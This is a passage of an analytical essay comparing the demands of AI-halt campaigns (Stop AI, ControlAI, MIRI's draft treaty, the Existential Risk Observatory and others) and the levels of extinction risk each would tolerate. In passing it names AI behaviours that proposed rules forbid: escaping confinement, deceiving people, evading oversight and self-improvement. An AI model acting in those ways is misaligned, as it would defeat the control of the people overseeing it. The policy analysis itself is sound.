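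Stop AI proposes a new federal agency to protect Americans from AI. Its members could not profit from the technology and would need an expert understanding of it. "Most importantly", they would have to believe that the control problem, or how to control an AGI's behaviour, is impossible to solve. Stop AI fears that anyone else would fail to enforce a permanent ban. This requirement would help make the ban permanent, since an official who was persuaded by a new method of control would no longer be qualified for the job. But it also undermines Stop AI's demand that developers prove absolute safety, because the officials judging the proof would already have decided that it was impossible.

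### The claim of more than 99%

In the October 2024 press release, Stop AI put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction at "greater than 99%". Its stated reason was that nobody could prove otherwise, but a lack of proof against a claim doesn't make it 99% likely to be true. Ellen, defending the release, admitted that it contained "a reasoning leap".

Stop AI's argument jumps between two separate cases for a ban. The first is that AGI should be banned unless it is proved safe. This doesn't depend on an estimate of the risk and would be just as strong if the risk were one in a million, but it persuades only people who accept that strict standard. The second is that AGI will almost certainly kill everyone. People don't have to accept the strict standard to be persuaded by this, because practically anybody would ban a machine that was almost certain to kill everyone.

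Ellen tried to supply the missing argument for near-certainty. He calls asking people for their p(doom) "a lousy epistemic process". In outline, he argues that an AGI would consist of hardware and code that maintain and reproduce themselves. Machine parts work well under conditions that kill people, such as extreme temperatures and harsh chemicals. Over time, the parts that best secure the conditions they need will spread, as in natural selection, and no control system can track and correct all the effects on the outside world. He concludes that extinction would follow whatever the AGI "wants", even if engineers had built working alignment mechanisms into it. This is much stronger than the proposal's claim that an AGI might come to want something fatal.

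Commenters on *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* were not convinced. One pointed out that semiconductor factories are full of automated systems, yet their failures don't accumulate until they kill everyone inside, because people and machines notice and correct errors. Ellen replied that factories depend on living workers and on a whole human economy to supply them, so a factory that became too deadly could not survive. An AGI that could maintain itself would not have that constraint. This is a good answer, but it removes only one safeguard, and Ellen still has to show that every other safeguard would fail. The commenter also doubted that an argument from evolution could justify 99% confidence when respected scientists so often get such arguments wrong.

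The figure also depends on Ellen's phrase "over a long enough period". If the chance of extinction is *p* every year, the chance that it happens within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches certainty as *n* grows for any *p* above zero. At 1% a year it passes 99% after about 460 years, and at one in a million a year after about 4.6 million years. The same is true of extinction from an asteroid impact, so a figure above 99% with no time limit is little evidence of how dangerous AGI is. If people got better at correcting failures, the total might stay low. A risk that began at 1% and halved every year would total less than 2% over any period. Ellen believes that failures would accumulate instead, but at "some unknown rate", and his conclusion depends on that rate.

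Joseph Miller expressed respect for the blockaders but objected on political grounds. He urged them not to tie Stop AI to the 99% claim, because even their "natural supporters in PauseAI" would have to say that they broadly agreed but rejected the claim that extinction was certain. Stop AI was also asking its allies to defend a claim it did not need, since people can support a ban on AI that has not been proved safe without believing that it is almost certain to kill them.

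Stop AI had stopped using the figure by the following spring. In a press release of 16 April 2025, it cited a survey in which, it said, 2,778 AI researchers gave AGI a 19% chance of causing extinction, and it repeated that number in a July release. It is unclear whether Miller's comment had anything to do with the change. Stop AI still sometimes wrote as if extinction were certain. Both releases carry the headline "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!", and the proposal says that if China continues developing AGI, "it is going to cause our extinction".

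The difference between the two arguments also matters in court. In 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a Stop AI organiser who had sat in front of OpenAI's chained doors in February 2025 (CBS News, *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*, 2026). Her lawyer had planned a necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. A lack of proof that AI is safe is hardly an emergency, so a defendant using this defence has good reason to stress that disaster is likely and near. The jury rejected the defence, though possibly for reasons unrelated to AI.

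### From GPT-4 to superintelligence

Stop AI's public demands have become narrower than its proposal, at least in their wording. In both of its 2025 press releases, it called for a permanent ban on AGI and the closure of every project working towards it, including OpenAI. It did not mention destroying models at GPT-4's level or imposing either compute cap. It used OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which GPT-4 does not meet. But Stop AI called o3 "potentially AGI" in the same releases, so it may have expected the ban to cover some existing models.

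In its releases, Stop AI argues that nobody can have evidence that a system "smarter than all of humanity" will stay safe forever. That describes superintelligence, but the ban is on AGI. According to the proposal, the two are linked because an AGI more capable than any one person could "quickly morph" into a superintelligence by improving itself. If self-improvement turned out to be slow or easy to interrupt, the argument would support a ban on superintelligence but not obviously one on AGI.

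Superintelligence became more prominent from late 2025. In a statement quoted by the technology blog Techdirt, Stop AI warned that Kirchner might be dangerous and said it had alerted the big companies "developing artificial superintelligence". Morgan reported that by February 2026 the group's goal was a binding international ban on both AGI and superintelligence. Before Kaufmyn's trial, about 20 members called for a full stop to both, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). News coverage of her jailing in August was mainly about superintelligence. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*, for example, describes the blockade as a call to end the race to develop it.

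This is thin evidence that Stop AI would now let AGI go ahead. Much of the wording is the reporters' own, and it varies. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026) describes the demand as a permanent ban on "the development of AI", which taken literally is broader than anything in the proposal. The group may also simply have adopted the terms of the wider debate. The open letter of October 2025 was also about superintelligence, but its signatories asked for a prohibition "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation in September 2026 for a permanent ban on superintelligence.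 Like Stop AI, he wants a permanent ban, but his would cover less.

Stop AI still demanded a permanent ban after it expelled Kirchner, a founder, in November 2025. By Morgan's account, he was apparently frustrated that the group was moving away from its more radical message. Hall had started that move because he thought frightened people "just kind of shut down". After the expulsion, Ellen, by then an adviser, publicly asked people to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027.

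Kaufmyn, who sits on the group's leadership council, told Morgan that Stop AI wanted to be honest about the stakes without making the message "all doom". She herself wanted people to demand that billionaires stop building technologies that could destroy their lives "when we are telling them not to". This objection is about consent, and the group had already made a version of it by citing a poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. The objection broadens Stop AI's appeal, because people can object to being overruled without believing that extinction is likely or that safety is impossible to prove. But it is a poor basis for a permanent ban, because the public could later consent.

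## What has ControlAI asked governments and parliamentarians to accept?

In October 2023 ControlAI proposed a level of extinction risk that the law would accept. The official texts of PauseAI and Stop AI contain no such level. More than 100 British parliamentarians later signed a ControlAI statement that contains neither a risk level nor a ban. By June 2026 ControlAI was asking Canadian politicians to support an outright ban on superintelligence, and it no longer mentioned an acceptable level of risk.

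### An "acceptable" risk

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil 2023), ControlAI's policy paper for the Bletchley Park summit, proposed that governments sort AI development into three tiers by training compute. Above a "moratorium threshold", initially 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, only a new international body could develop AI. Between that and a lower "danger threshold", companies could go ahead if they persuaded a regulator that the extinction risk was acceptably low. Smaller projects, which Miotti and Wasil believed were the great majority, would carry on as before.

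The rule for the middle tier, "gating critical experiments", puts the burden of proof on developers, who must show that their practices keep risks "below an acceptable level". The international body would set that threshold, and a company whose system was known to carry a one-in-a-billion risk could presumably get approval.

Miotti and Wasil don't give a number for extinction risk. The closest they come is an example from nuclear safety, which they misdescribe. They write that anyone who wants to build an American reactor must show that it has less than a 0.1% chance of increasing cancer risks for people living nearby. The actual goal, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, is that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of dying of cancer. About 1 American in 500 dies of cancer each year, so the goal allows an added risk of roughly 2 in a million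 a year.

The two readings would give very different limits for AI. A 0.1% chance of extinction equals eight million expected deaths, while a 2 in a million chance equals 16,000. The slip shows how much the meaning of "acceptable" can vary when nobody specifies a number. Miotti and Wasil were suggesting a method to borrow, not a limit for AI, so neither figure is ControlAI's.

Miotti and Wasil also give examples of what a regulator might require. A company might have to understand how its system reaches conclusions, make a convincing case that the system can't deceive people on its own, or show that breaking the system's safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. But they admit that AI experts don't know how to show that a system is safe. The middle tier could therefore have been closed in practice from its first day, whatever level of risk the authorities chose, because companies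 would have had no way to show that they had met the threshold.

Some of their wording is stricter. They write that an "adequate" result at Bletchley would include agreement that the safety of very advanced AI "must be proven" before anyone develops or deploys it. They also wanted Britain to pioneer "Safety Proofs", but Britain would start by drawing up a "minimal list of properties" for developers to demonstrate, which falls far short of certainty. By "proven" they seem to mean something like demonstrated to an inspector's satisfaction.

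The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be at the top of this system. Miotti and Wasil compare it to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It would be the world's only AGI project and would work in closed facilities on an isolated network. PauseAI rejects this kind of arrangement as a "single point of failure". The moratorium would end, at least for MAGIC, once its researchers and world leaders had "compelling affirmative evidence" that they could develop powerful AI safely.

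MAGIC would do frontier research in the meantime, and here too Miotti and Wasil ask only that it keep extinction risks "below an acceptable level". This is very hard to reconcile with a zero-risk standard, because they would let MAGIC run some risk of killing everyone so that people could learn to control AI. They would also give governments a "kill switch" to halt a training run or withdraw a model once the risk passed an acceptable threshold. Officials would practise using it, for example by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

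Miotti and Wasil count the cost of stopping too much as well, since a badly placed moratorium threshold could delay some safe AI. (They write that this would happen if the threshold were "too high", and that AGI might slip through if it were "too low", which is the wrong way round for a cap on compute.)

They did not think the AI of 2023 was dangerous enough to cause extinction, but they proposed a cap well below outside estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4 (OpenAI has not published a figure). The cap would have prevented any company from training another model on that scale. They wanted a wide margin partly because better algorithms get more out of the same compute, and they expected MAGIC to revise the cap as techniques improved. Engineers routinely use such margins without believing that every risk is intolerable.

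The paper was partly an attack on responsible scaling policies, which are voluntary promises by AI companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities and manage what they find. Miotti and Wasil object that these policies let a company continue until auditors show that its model is dangerous, and that the company decides "what level of risk is worth incurring". The second objection is close to the consent objection, and it would apply even if the company had chosen a very low level of risk.

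The two also drafted a treaty whose main provision would ban developing AI above an agreed compute threshold. They hoped to present it to governments at a second summit six months after Bletchley and have most of the major AI powers sign within a year. The second summit took place on time, in Seoul, but no country signed a moratorium.

### Twenty years without superintelligence

ControlAI's next big plan, *A Narrow Path*, came out in October 2024 and focuses much more on time. In it, ControlAI asks what response to extinction risk would solve the problem for at least 20 years without one country imposing the solution on the others. Its answer has three phases. Countries would first pass laws to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undermining those laws. In the last phase, scientists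 would lay the foundations for "transformative AI under human control".

The laws would have to satisfy four conditions:

- No AI improves other AIs.
- No AI is able to break out of the environment its developers have confined it to.
- No AI is "unbounded", meaning that nobody can give a robust argument for why it won't use certain dangerous capabilities.
- No AI reaches a superhuman level at general tasks.

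ControlAI calls for measures strong enough to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. This wording describes how long the measures should be able to last, which doesn't necessarily mean that no evidence could shorten the period. It is unclear from the plan's summary whether ControlAI would want governments to consider an excellent case for safety if researchers had one in the fifth year.

ControlAI also doesn't give a level of risk in the summary at which development could resume. The last phase depends on a stable international system and on scientific progress, including a "science and metrology of intelligence", meaning reliable ways to measure it. Regulators would need such measurements to apply the 2023 threshold, so the last phase could allow them to return to it. Alternatively, "transformative AI" may mean something well short of superintelligence, which would give people the cures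 and cheap energy ControlAI looks forward to without a machine that far exceeds them. But ControlAI writes that the earlier phases prevent "rogue" superintelligence, which suggests that an authorised one might be acceptable. One commenter on *A Narrow Path* understood its core idea to be something like a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors, which is close to MAGIC.

The most disputed condition was that no AI may improve other AIs. ControlAI would forbid AI from playing a major role in AI research, but would let it correct a programmer's typos or write trivial functions. A critic replied that the rule would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. One of the plan's authors answered that it covered only "found systems", meaning AI that a computer arrives at through mathematical optimisation rather than software that people write, and that this made the policy significantly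 less burdensome. Another commenter asked whether the definition still covered ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI, since developers also use optimisation to find the numbers inside those models. It clearly does, so the definition reduces the burden less than it seems to.

The author's reply suggests that ControlAI considers the downsides of a safety rule when drafting it. This is only mild evidence against a zero-risk standard, because the author may have believed that ordinary software carries no extinction risk, so that leaving it out would not make the rule less safe.

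### What British parliamentarians signed

By December 2024, ControlAI was asking the British lawmakers it briefed to support a four-sentence public statement. The statement is far milder than the plan ControlAI had just published, which aimed to prevent superintelligence for two decades.

According to the opening sentence, Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. This echoes the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Strictly, a member who signs agrees only that these people said so, which is a matter of record. Most signatories presumably share the worry, but signing doesn't commit them to a particular estimate of the risk, such as 10% or 1%.

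In the next sentence, signatories agree that specialised AI boosts growth, innovation and public services. Hardly anyone would refuse to sign because of this claim, and it reassures members who don't want to look hostile to technology.

The next claim is the strongest: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." ControlAI wrote "would" rather than "might" and made no exception for a superintelligence that people had learned to control. Read literally, the claim is a good reason never to build one, though the statement does not include that conclusion. The claim is about security, which governments protect in many ways, so a hawkish parliamentarian could sign the statement and still decide that Britain should get a superintelligence before its enemies do.

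According to the final sentence, which contains the only request, Britain can "secure the benefits and mitigate the risks of AI" by keeping its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful systems. Labour made that promise in the manifesto on which it won the 2024 election, so a Labour MP who signs is asking for something the party had already offered. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, and someone who held a zero-risk standard would want it eliminated. Compulsory testing, a licensing system and a total ban would all count as binding regulation.

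A member who signs therefore publicly supports binding rules for the most powerful AI and opposes leaving the companies to regulate themselves. The member has not agreed to prohibit superintelligence, negotiate a treaty, cap compute or vote for any particular bill. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* accurately describes the organisation's first supporters as "recognizing extinction risks from AI and supporting binding regulation".

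More than 20 parliamentarians signed within the first three months, which ControlAI says was more than one in three of those it briefed. The total passed 100 in December 2025 and had reached 125 by early May 2026.

The list of parliamentarians that ControlAI displayed in mid-May 2026 has 120 people on it, counting one MP who appears twice only once. Of these, 44 sit in the House of Commons, 44 in the House of Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, whose members can't vote on bills at Westminster. The 44 MPs make up about 7% of the Commons and range from John McDonnell on the left to the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne. The peers include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. Getting such a varied group to agree is an achievement, but it was easier because the statement asks for so little.

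ControlAI is less careful in presenting the list. It invites members to appear as supporters "of our statement", but above the names it says that parliamentarians "support our campaign". The campaign aims to ban superintelligence, so a reader could easily conclude that over 100 British politicians want that ban. Some surely do, but we can't tell which ones from the signatures.

### The ban ControlAI already wanted

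ControlAI dates its Direct Institutional Plan to March 2025, a few months after the British statement. The plan is to design policies against superintelligence and then inform everyone who matters in a democracy about them, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists. The first national policy it lists is "banning the deliberate development of superintelligence", followed by bans on dangerous abilities that could lead to superintelligence, such as hacking and automated AI research, and a licensing system for other advanced AI.

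ControlAI worked these policies out in a short brief that campaigners could use in any country. In ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the four conditions from 2024 become prohibitions that a national regulator would enforce. The regulator could take away the licence of a developer who broke them, delete its AI systems, or even bring a criminal case. The treatment of compute is quite different from that in 2023:

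| Training run | Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | ControlAI's brief, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Free, or allowed with evidence of acceptable risk if above the danger threshold | No training licence needed |
| 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Banned outside MAGIC | No training licence needed |
| Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Banned outside MAGIC | Allowed with a licence |
| Any size, if the AI would surpass humans at general tasks | No separate rule | Banned |

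ControlAI had become more lenient on compute. In 2023 it would have stopped companies from training another GPT-4, but by 2025 it would have licensed them to train a much larger model. Its strict rule now applied to what the finished system could do. Like PauseAI's capability limit, this rule would cover a small but highly capable model.

For AI below the human level, the brief still has a kind of threshold. A developer applying for a training licence must have a plan for shutting down systems that pose "unacceptable levels of risk", levels that governments had committed at the Seoul summit to identify. Developers would also need a safety case, which ControlAI explains as a robust argument that an AI won't use the capabilities of concern. Since a robust argument can still be wrong, ControlAI would tolerate some risk by letting people run advanced AI on that basis.

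ControlAI's brief would not let developers build superintelligence, however good their safety case. Under the brief, AI systems "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". A board could define "key regulatory thresholds", but ControlAI doesn't say whether the board could ever lift this prohibition.

The prohibition is also broader than its title, "No Superintelligent AIs", suggests. ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan defines superintelligence as AI "more intelligent than all of humanity combined", but the brief would also forbid a far weaker system, one slightly better than a capable person at most tasks, which many people would call AGI. As worded, ControlAI's ban would cover much the same systems as Stop AI's, though it would leave existing models alone.

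### Prohibition in Canada and a bill in Britain

The statement that ControlAI was offering Canadian politicians in June 2026 is an open call for Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime "to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI". It includes no end date, no condition for lifting the prohibition and no probability of extinction.

The Canadian text treats superintelligence as bad in itself, saying that many AI systems are "benign" but superintelligent AI "is not". In support, it reports that experts and company heads have warned of an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". This is stronger than the statement they signed in 2023, which called both risks global priorities but did not say they were equally large.

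Less obviously, ControlAI also made the danger to national security part of the definition of superintelligence in its Canadian statement. In the British statement, that danger is a claim about superintelligence that a parliamentarian could dispute. The Canadian statement defines superintelligent AI systems as those that "can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", so a system that couldn't do these things wouldn't be superintelligent. As with ControlAI's British bill, the ban would then depend on whether a system could cause a disaster, however unlikely the disaster was. A lawmaker who accepts such a definition doesn't need to estimate the risk, which makes the law easier to write.

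By June 2026 the Canadian statement had 13 named supporters, nine MPs and four senators, from several parties. The real number was larger, because one MP, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois's MPs. The Canadian supporters have committed themselves to much more than the British signatories have, but they support a negotiation between countries, so a Canadian senator could sign the statement and still vote against a law that banned superintelligence in Canada alone.

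ControlAI printed several expert endorsements under the statement. In one, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal who also runs an organisation called Evitable, supports the ban by appealing to a risk threshold, writing that "we need effective regulation that reduces the risk to an acceptable level". He adds that developers can't comply with any effective regulation at present because they don't understand what they are building. Krueger was speaking for himself, but Miotti and Wasil had reasoned in much the same way in 2023. If ControlAI still reasons this way, it wants a prohibition because no developer can show that it has met the threshold.

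In Britain the route to a statutory ban has been slower. ControlAI drafted a bill with the help of parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office. In 2025 it said the draft bill was meant to turn its policies, including a ban on superintelligence, into law. In May 2026 it was still inviting members to "field" the bill, which it described as a "surgical" bill to regulate frontier AI, without mentioning a ban. By September politicians were pursuing a ControlAI bill against superintelligence, possibly in a revised form, but it had not become law. ControlAI looks for the bill's champions separately from the statement's supporters, so the 125 signatories are not necessarily votes for the bill.

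### A change of mind or a change of audience?

ControlAI's view hardened between 2023 and 2025, which may explain all this. Miotti and Wasil had described a moratorium that MAGIC could lift once it had compelling evidence, whereas the 2025 brief sets no conditions under which superintelligence would be allowed. ControlAI had also lost any confidence it had in safety testing. In *Designing the DIP*, it criticises the "astounding lack of reliability" of even the most basic tests and points out that a company could ignore a bad result and build superintelligence anyway. ControlAI would therefore have little use for a rule that depends on measuring risk.

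ControlAI seems to have made its British statement milder than its Canadian one to suit the politics of each country. In Britain, it could ask MPs to hold the government to an existing promise of regulation, which was much easier to sign than a call for a ban few people had heard of. A hardening of ControlAI's views can't explain the difference. It had already published its 20-year plan when it started collecting British signatures, and by the following March it was openly calling for a ban. The two statements were also on its website within three weeks of each other in 2026, with different demands.

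The British text has also stayed mild because ControlAI can't easily rewrite a statement that over 100 people have signed. When PauseAI removed one word from its own statement, it had to offer to remove the names of any signatories who objected. Changing "regulation" to "prohibition" would be far more awkward, so the old wording is poor evidence of what ControlAI wants now.

Adapting its wording to the audience is slightly at odds with ControlAI's own account of its strategy. In *Designing the DIP*, it criticises people in AI safety who for over a decade have been "saying different things when speaking to AI insiders versus outsiders", calls for plans to be public, and argues that hiding beliefs destroys trust. ControlAI can fairly respond that its complaint is mainly about people who hid the risk of extinction, and that the British statement includes that risk in its first sentence. It has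 also published its wish for a ban where any MP can read it. Still, an MP who read only the statement's four sentences would not learn that the organisation collecting the signatures wants to outlaw superintelligence.

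## What conditions do other calls for a halt set?

Research institutes and other nonprofits published their own demands while PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI were campaigning. Three of the best known are short statements written to gather signatures: the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction of May 2023, and the statement on superintelligence of October 2025. Two others are treaty proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommended a milder one, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Scholefield and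 Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit.

None of these calls for a halt requires zero risk, but they differ on who should decide when the halt ends and on what evidence.

### Three statements for signature

The signatories of the March 2023 letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months", and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't do so quickly. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

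The six-month pause did not depend on the protocols. A company could have met the signatories' first request by waiting until the autumn and then resuming training, without writing any protocols. But the signatories also set a condition with no time limit, that people should develop powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks "manageable".

"Beyond a reasonable doubt" comes from the criminal courts, where juries can convict without being certain. American judges who have put a number on it have tended to choose about 90%. Applied to a machine that might kill everyone, that standard would allow a 10% chance of extinction, which the signatories almost certainly did not want. They also wrote that the confidence needed should grow with the size of a system's possible effects, so they would presumably have required much more than 90% for a superintelligence.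 The word "manageable" still allows for some risk.

The Center for AI Safety's statement does not call for a halt. Its signatories agreed that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to society such as pandemics and nuclear war. Governments pay for vaccines and negotiate over missiles, but they have never tried to eliminate either danger whatever the sacrifice. A signatory might favour a ban or just more research grants, and the company heads who signed kept building more powerful models.

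The October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there was both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed "safely and controllably". Tens of thousands of people signed it, according to the 2026 version of Scher and colleagues' paper.

The scientific condition is close to PauseAI's "broad consensus" and just as vague. There could be a broad consensus even if a tenth of AI researchers still expected a catastrophe, and researchers who call something safe rarely mean that it has no risk. The public condition turns the consent objection into a requirement that could be met, because strong support doesn't require everyone to agree and a single refusal would not block superintelligence forever. But the organisers did not specify whether the public means American voters or all eight billion people,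 or who would ask them.

Scher and colleagues paraphrase the demand as a prohibition "until" both conditions hold, which suggests the ban would then end automatically. Under the original wording, a government could keep the ban even after both conditions were met. Someone who wanted a permanent ban could therefore sign, and so could someone who expected scientists to agree within five years. This probably helped the organisers recruit signatories as different as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

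The two treaty plans are much longer, but they leave important answers open too:

| Text | Who decides | What evidence suffices | Room for remaining risk | Can the halt end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Companies, or governments if companies don't act | None for the six months; for powerful AI, confidence that the risks are "manageable" | Yes, by implication | Yes, after six months or more |
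| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nobody | None | Yes, since it calls for "mitigating" the risk | There is no halt |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Not stated | "Broad scientific consensus" on safety, plus "strong public buy-in" | Not stated, but scientists can agree that something is safe without certainty | Yes, but it need not |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | The United States and China, by consensus | Open to debate; suggestions include a years-long record of alignment research | Yes, by implication | Yes, if both countries agree |
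| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | AI safety institutes | Audits, and a safety case if the institutes want one | Yes, below an undefined "unacceptable" level | Yes, presumably when the institutes change their verdict |

### Two governments, each with a veto

Under MIRI's draft, countries would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. They would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers train more capable models within the limits. Scher and colleagues think the halt might last for decades.

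They want the halt to continue until AI development is "no longer catastrophically dangerous", and suggest several conditions for lifting it. Alignment researchers should have spent years successfully solving problems, and there should be an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. There should also be strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project that proceeds with "due caution". World leaders might add other conditions, such as dealing with mass unemployment.

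The draft's articles on duration and amendment contain none of these conditions. The agreement has "unlimited duration", and an Executive Council can amend it by consensus. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China. They could agree to end the halt the day after signing, however weak the evidence of safety, and either could keep it in place even after scientists had solved alignment. Other countries could attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, which the council would have to consider but could reject.

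A country could not escape the halt by leaving the agreement. It would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could attack its facilities as a last resort.

Scher and colleagues offer their draft as an example of how the prohibition in the October statement might work. The draft fits the scientific condition well, but it has no test of public buy-in, unless the American and Chinese governments are taken to represent everyone. A Brazilian who objected to companies risking her life without her consent could object just as much to two foreign governments doing it.

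The draft's definition of superintelligence covers any AI clever enough that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". As in ControlAI's British bill, the test is what the AI could do, whatever its goals, so even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would be illegal until the council amended the agreement. But Scher and colleagues do not expect the ban to be permanent, since they want to ensure that superintelligence, "when eventually developed", benefits humanity.

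### "Only" a 10% chance

Scher and colleagues begin by asking how governments should respond if there were "only" a 10% chance of human extinction. They later answer, "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable." This present-risk claim implies that a 20% chance is also unacceptable, but it implies nothing about a chance of 1% or one in a billion.

The word "only" is a concession to less pessimistic readers. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known people at MIRI, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. The preamble to MIRI's draft agreement expresses the same fear. Most governments don't believe this, so Scher and colleagues argue from a risk estimate that they think many experts accept. Their argument doesn't require them to decide whether a 1% risk would also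 be too high.

The expert figure that Scher and colleagues cite is weaker evidence of extinction risk than it looks. It comes from a 2023 survey of researchers in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". That could include disasters that some people survive, and the question assumed that AI would come to outperform humans at every task. The other 62% presumably gave lower figures or no answer. If better evidence put the real risk at 0.1%, Scher and colleagues would need a new argument to replace the one based on 10%, while someone who accepts no risk at all would not.

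To show that 10% is too much, they compare AI with other industries. Regulators impose strict safeguards, they write, on risks that are "hundreds of times less likely" and would cause "millions of times fewer fatalities". Their main example is nuclear power, where a regulator who insists on safeguards still lets the reactor run. The comparison can be turned into a rough limit. If "hundreds" means at least 100 and "millions" at least one million, the extinction risk with the same expected deaths as such an accident is at most:

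0.1 ÷ (100 × 1,000,000) = 0.000000001, or one in a billion.

Scher and colleagues don't do this calculation, and they might want a stricter limit because extinction would also prevent all future generations. But taking their comparison seriously still leads to a threshold, though a very low one.

Scher and colleagues' treatment of computer chips is even better evidence that they would tolerate some risk. They recognise that if countries dismantled all their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to stop it. They would nevertheless keep the chips, because they do not think the extra time is "clearly worth the cost" of losing them, and they describe their choice as an attempt to "balance costs and benefits". Someone who accepted no risk would destroy the chips, and Stop AI, which prefers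 the collapse of infrastructure to extinction, would presumably agree.

They also let people keep using existing models and train new ones up to the limit, though they admit that nobody knows how much training would make an AI dangerous. They expect that world leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project building superintelligence despite the agreement against the danger of ending the agreement and building it themselves. Leaders who chose to build it would be lifting the halt without any proof of safety.

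Scher and colleagues write that an illegal superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They think it would probably kill everyone, but demanding that it never happen is compatible with accepting some chance of it, just as an airline can insist that its planes must never crash and still fly them.

### A pause that waits for a verdict

The Existential Risk Observatory wants countries to agree now on a treaty to pause AI later, when AI safety institutes determine that the risks "have become unacceptable". When it first proposed the treaty in 2024, it said many people found PauseAI's immediate global pause politically unpalatable because the missing pieces of AGI might still take a long time to arrive. It also asked whether a pause was already necessary when AI could do so much good. But it wanted the rules in place beforehand because a sudden breakthrough might bring AGI within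 a few months of training.

The treaty would require developers to submit to audits if their models exceeded a compute threshold. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would examine these models during development. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that its development paused. Unlike ControlAI's 2023 plan, the treaty would make no exception for an international laboratory.

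Scholefield and colleagues do not define "unacceptable" in their recommendations. They list the kinds of danger that count (loss of control, other malfunctions and malicious use) but give no probability or number of deaths. The treaty therefore relies on a risk threshold that the institutes would set. They could require developers to prove that risks were below "quantified levels", but would not have to.

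Scholefield and colleagues cite an American goal as an example of a quantified risk level: a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage should be below 1 in 10,000 a year. This is a poor guide to acceptable extinction risk, because core damage can occur without killing anyone. An extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would add up to about 1% over a century.

The Observatory had been more specific in 2024, suggesting that companies could continue developing more general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% (1 in 50,000) a year. It described this as the level people accept for nuclear reactors. The figure is five times stricter than the goal for core damage, but it seems to have applied to each model separately. If a hundred models each carried that risk independently, the chance of losing control of at least one would be about 1 in 500 a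 year. The 2025 recommendations do not include the figure.

One reader of the 2024 proposal complained that it left the crucial details for the institutes to work out. The Observatory admitted that much was undecided, including when to pause. Scholefield and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the institutes could settle these details. They call the testing of AI models an immature science, and report that Britain's institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They cite Luca Righetti, who argues that if a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, it is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model that answers questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

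The treaty is inconsistent about what should happen when the institutes cannot determine a model's risk. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to stop if the evidence was unclear. But they also write that governments should ensure a pause if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which shifts the burden to the institutes and would let a developer continue while they were undecided. This ambiguity may matter more than the missing number, because the tests are most likely to be inconclusive.

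The institutes might also distrust one another. For security reasons, an institute may be able to thoroughly examine only models developed in its own country. American officials would then judge American companies, and China would have to accept their verdict.

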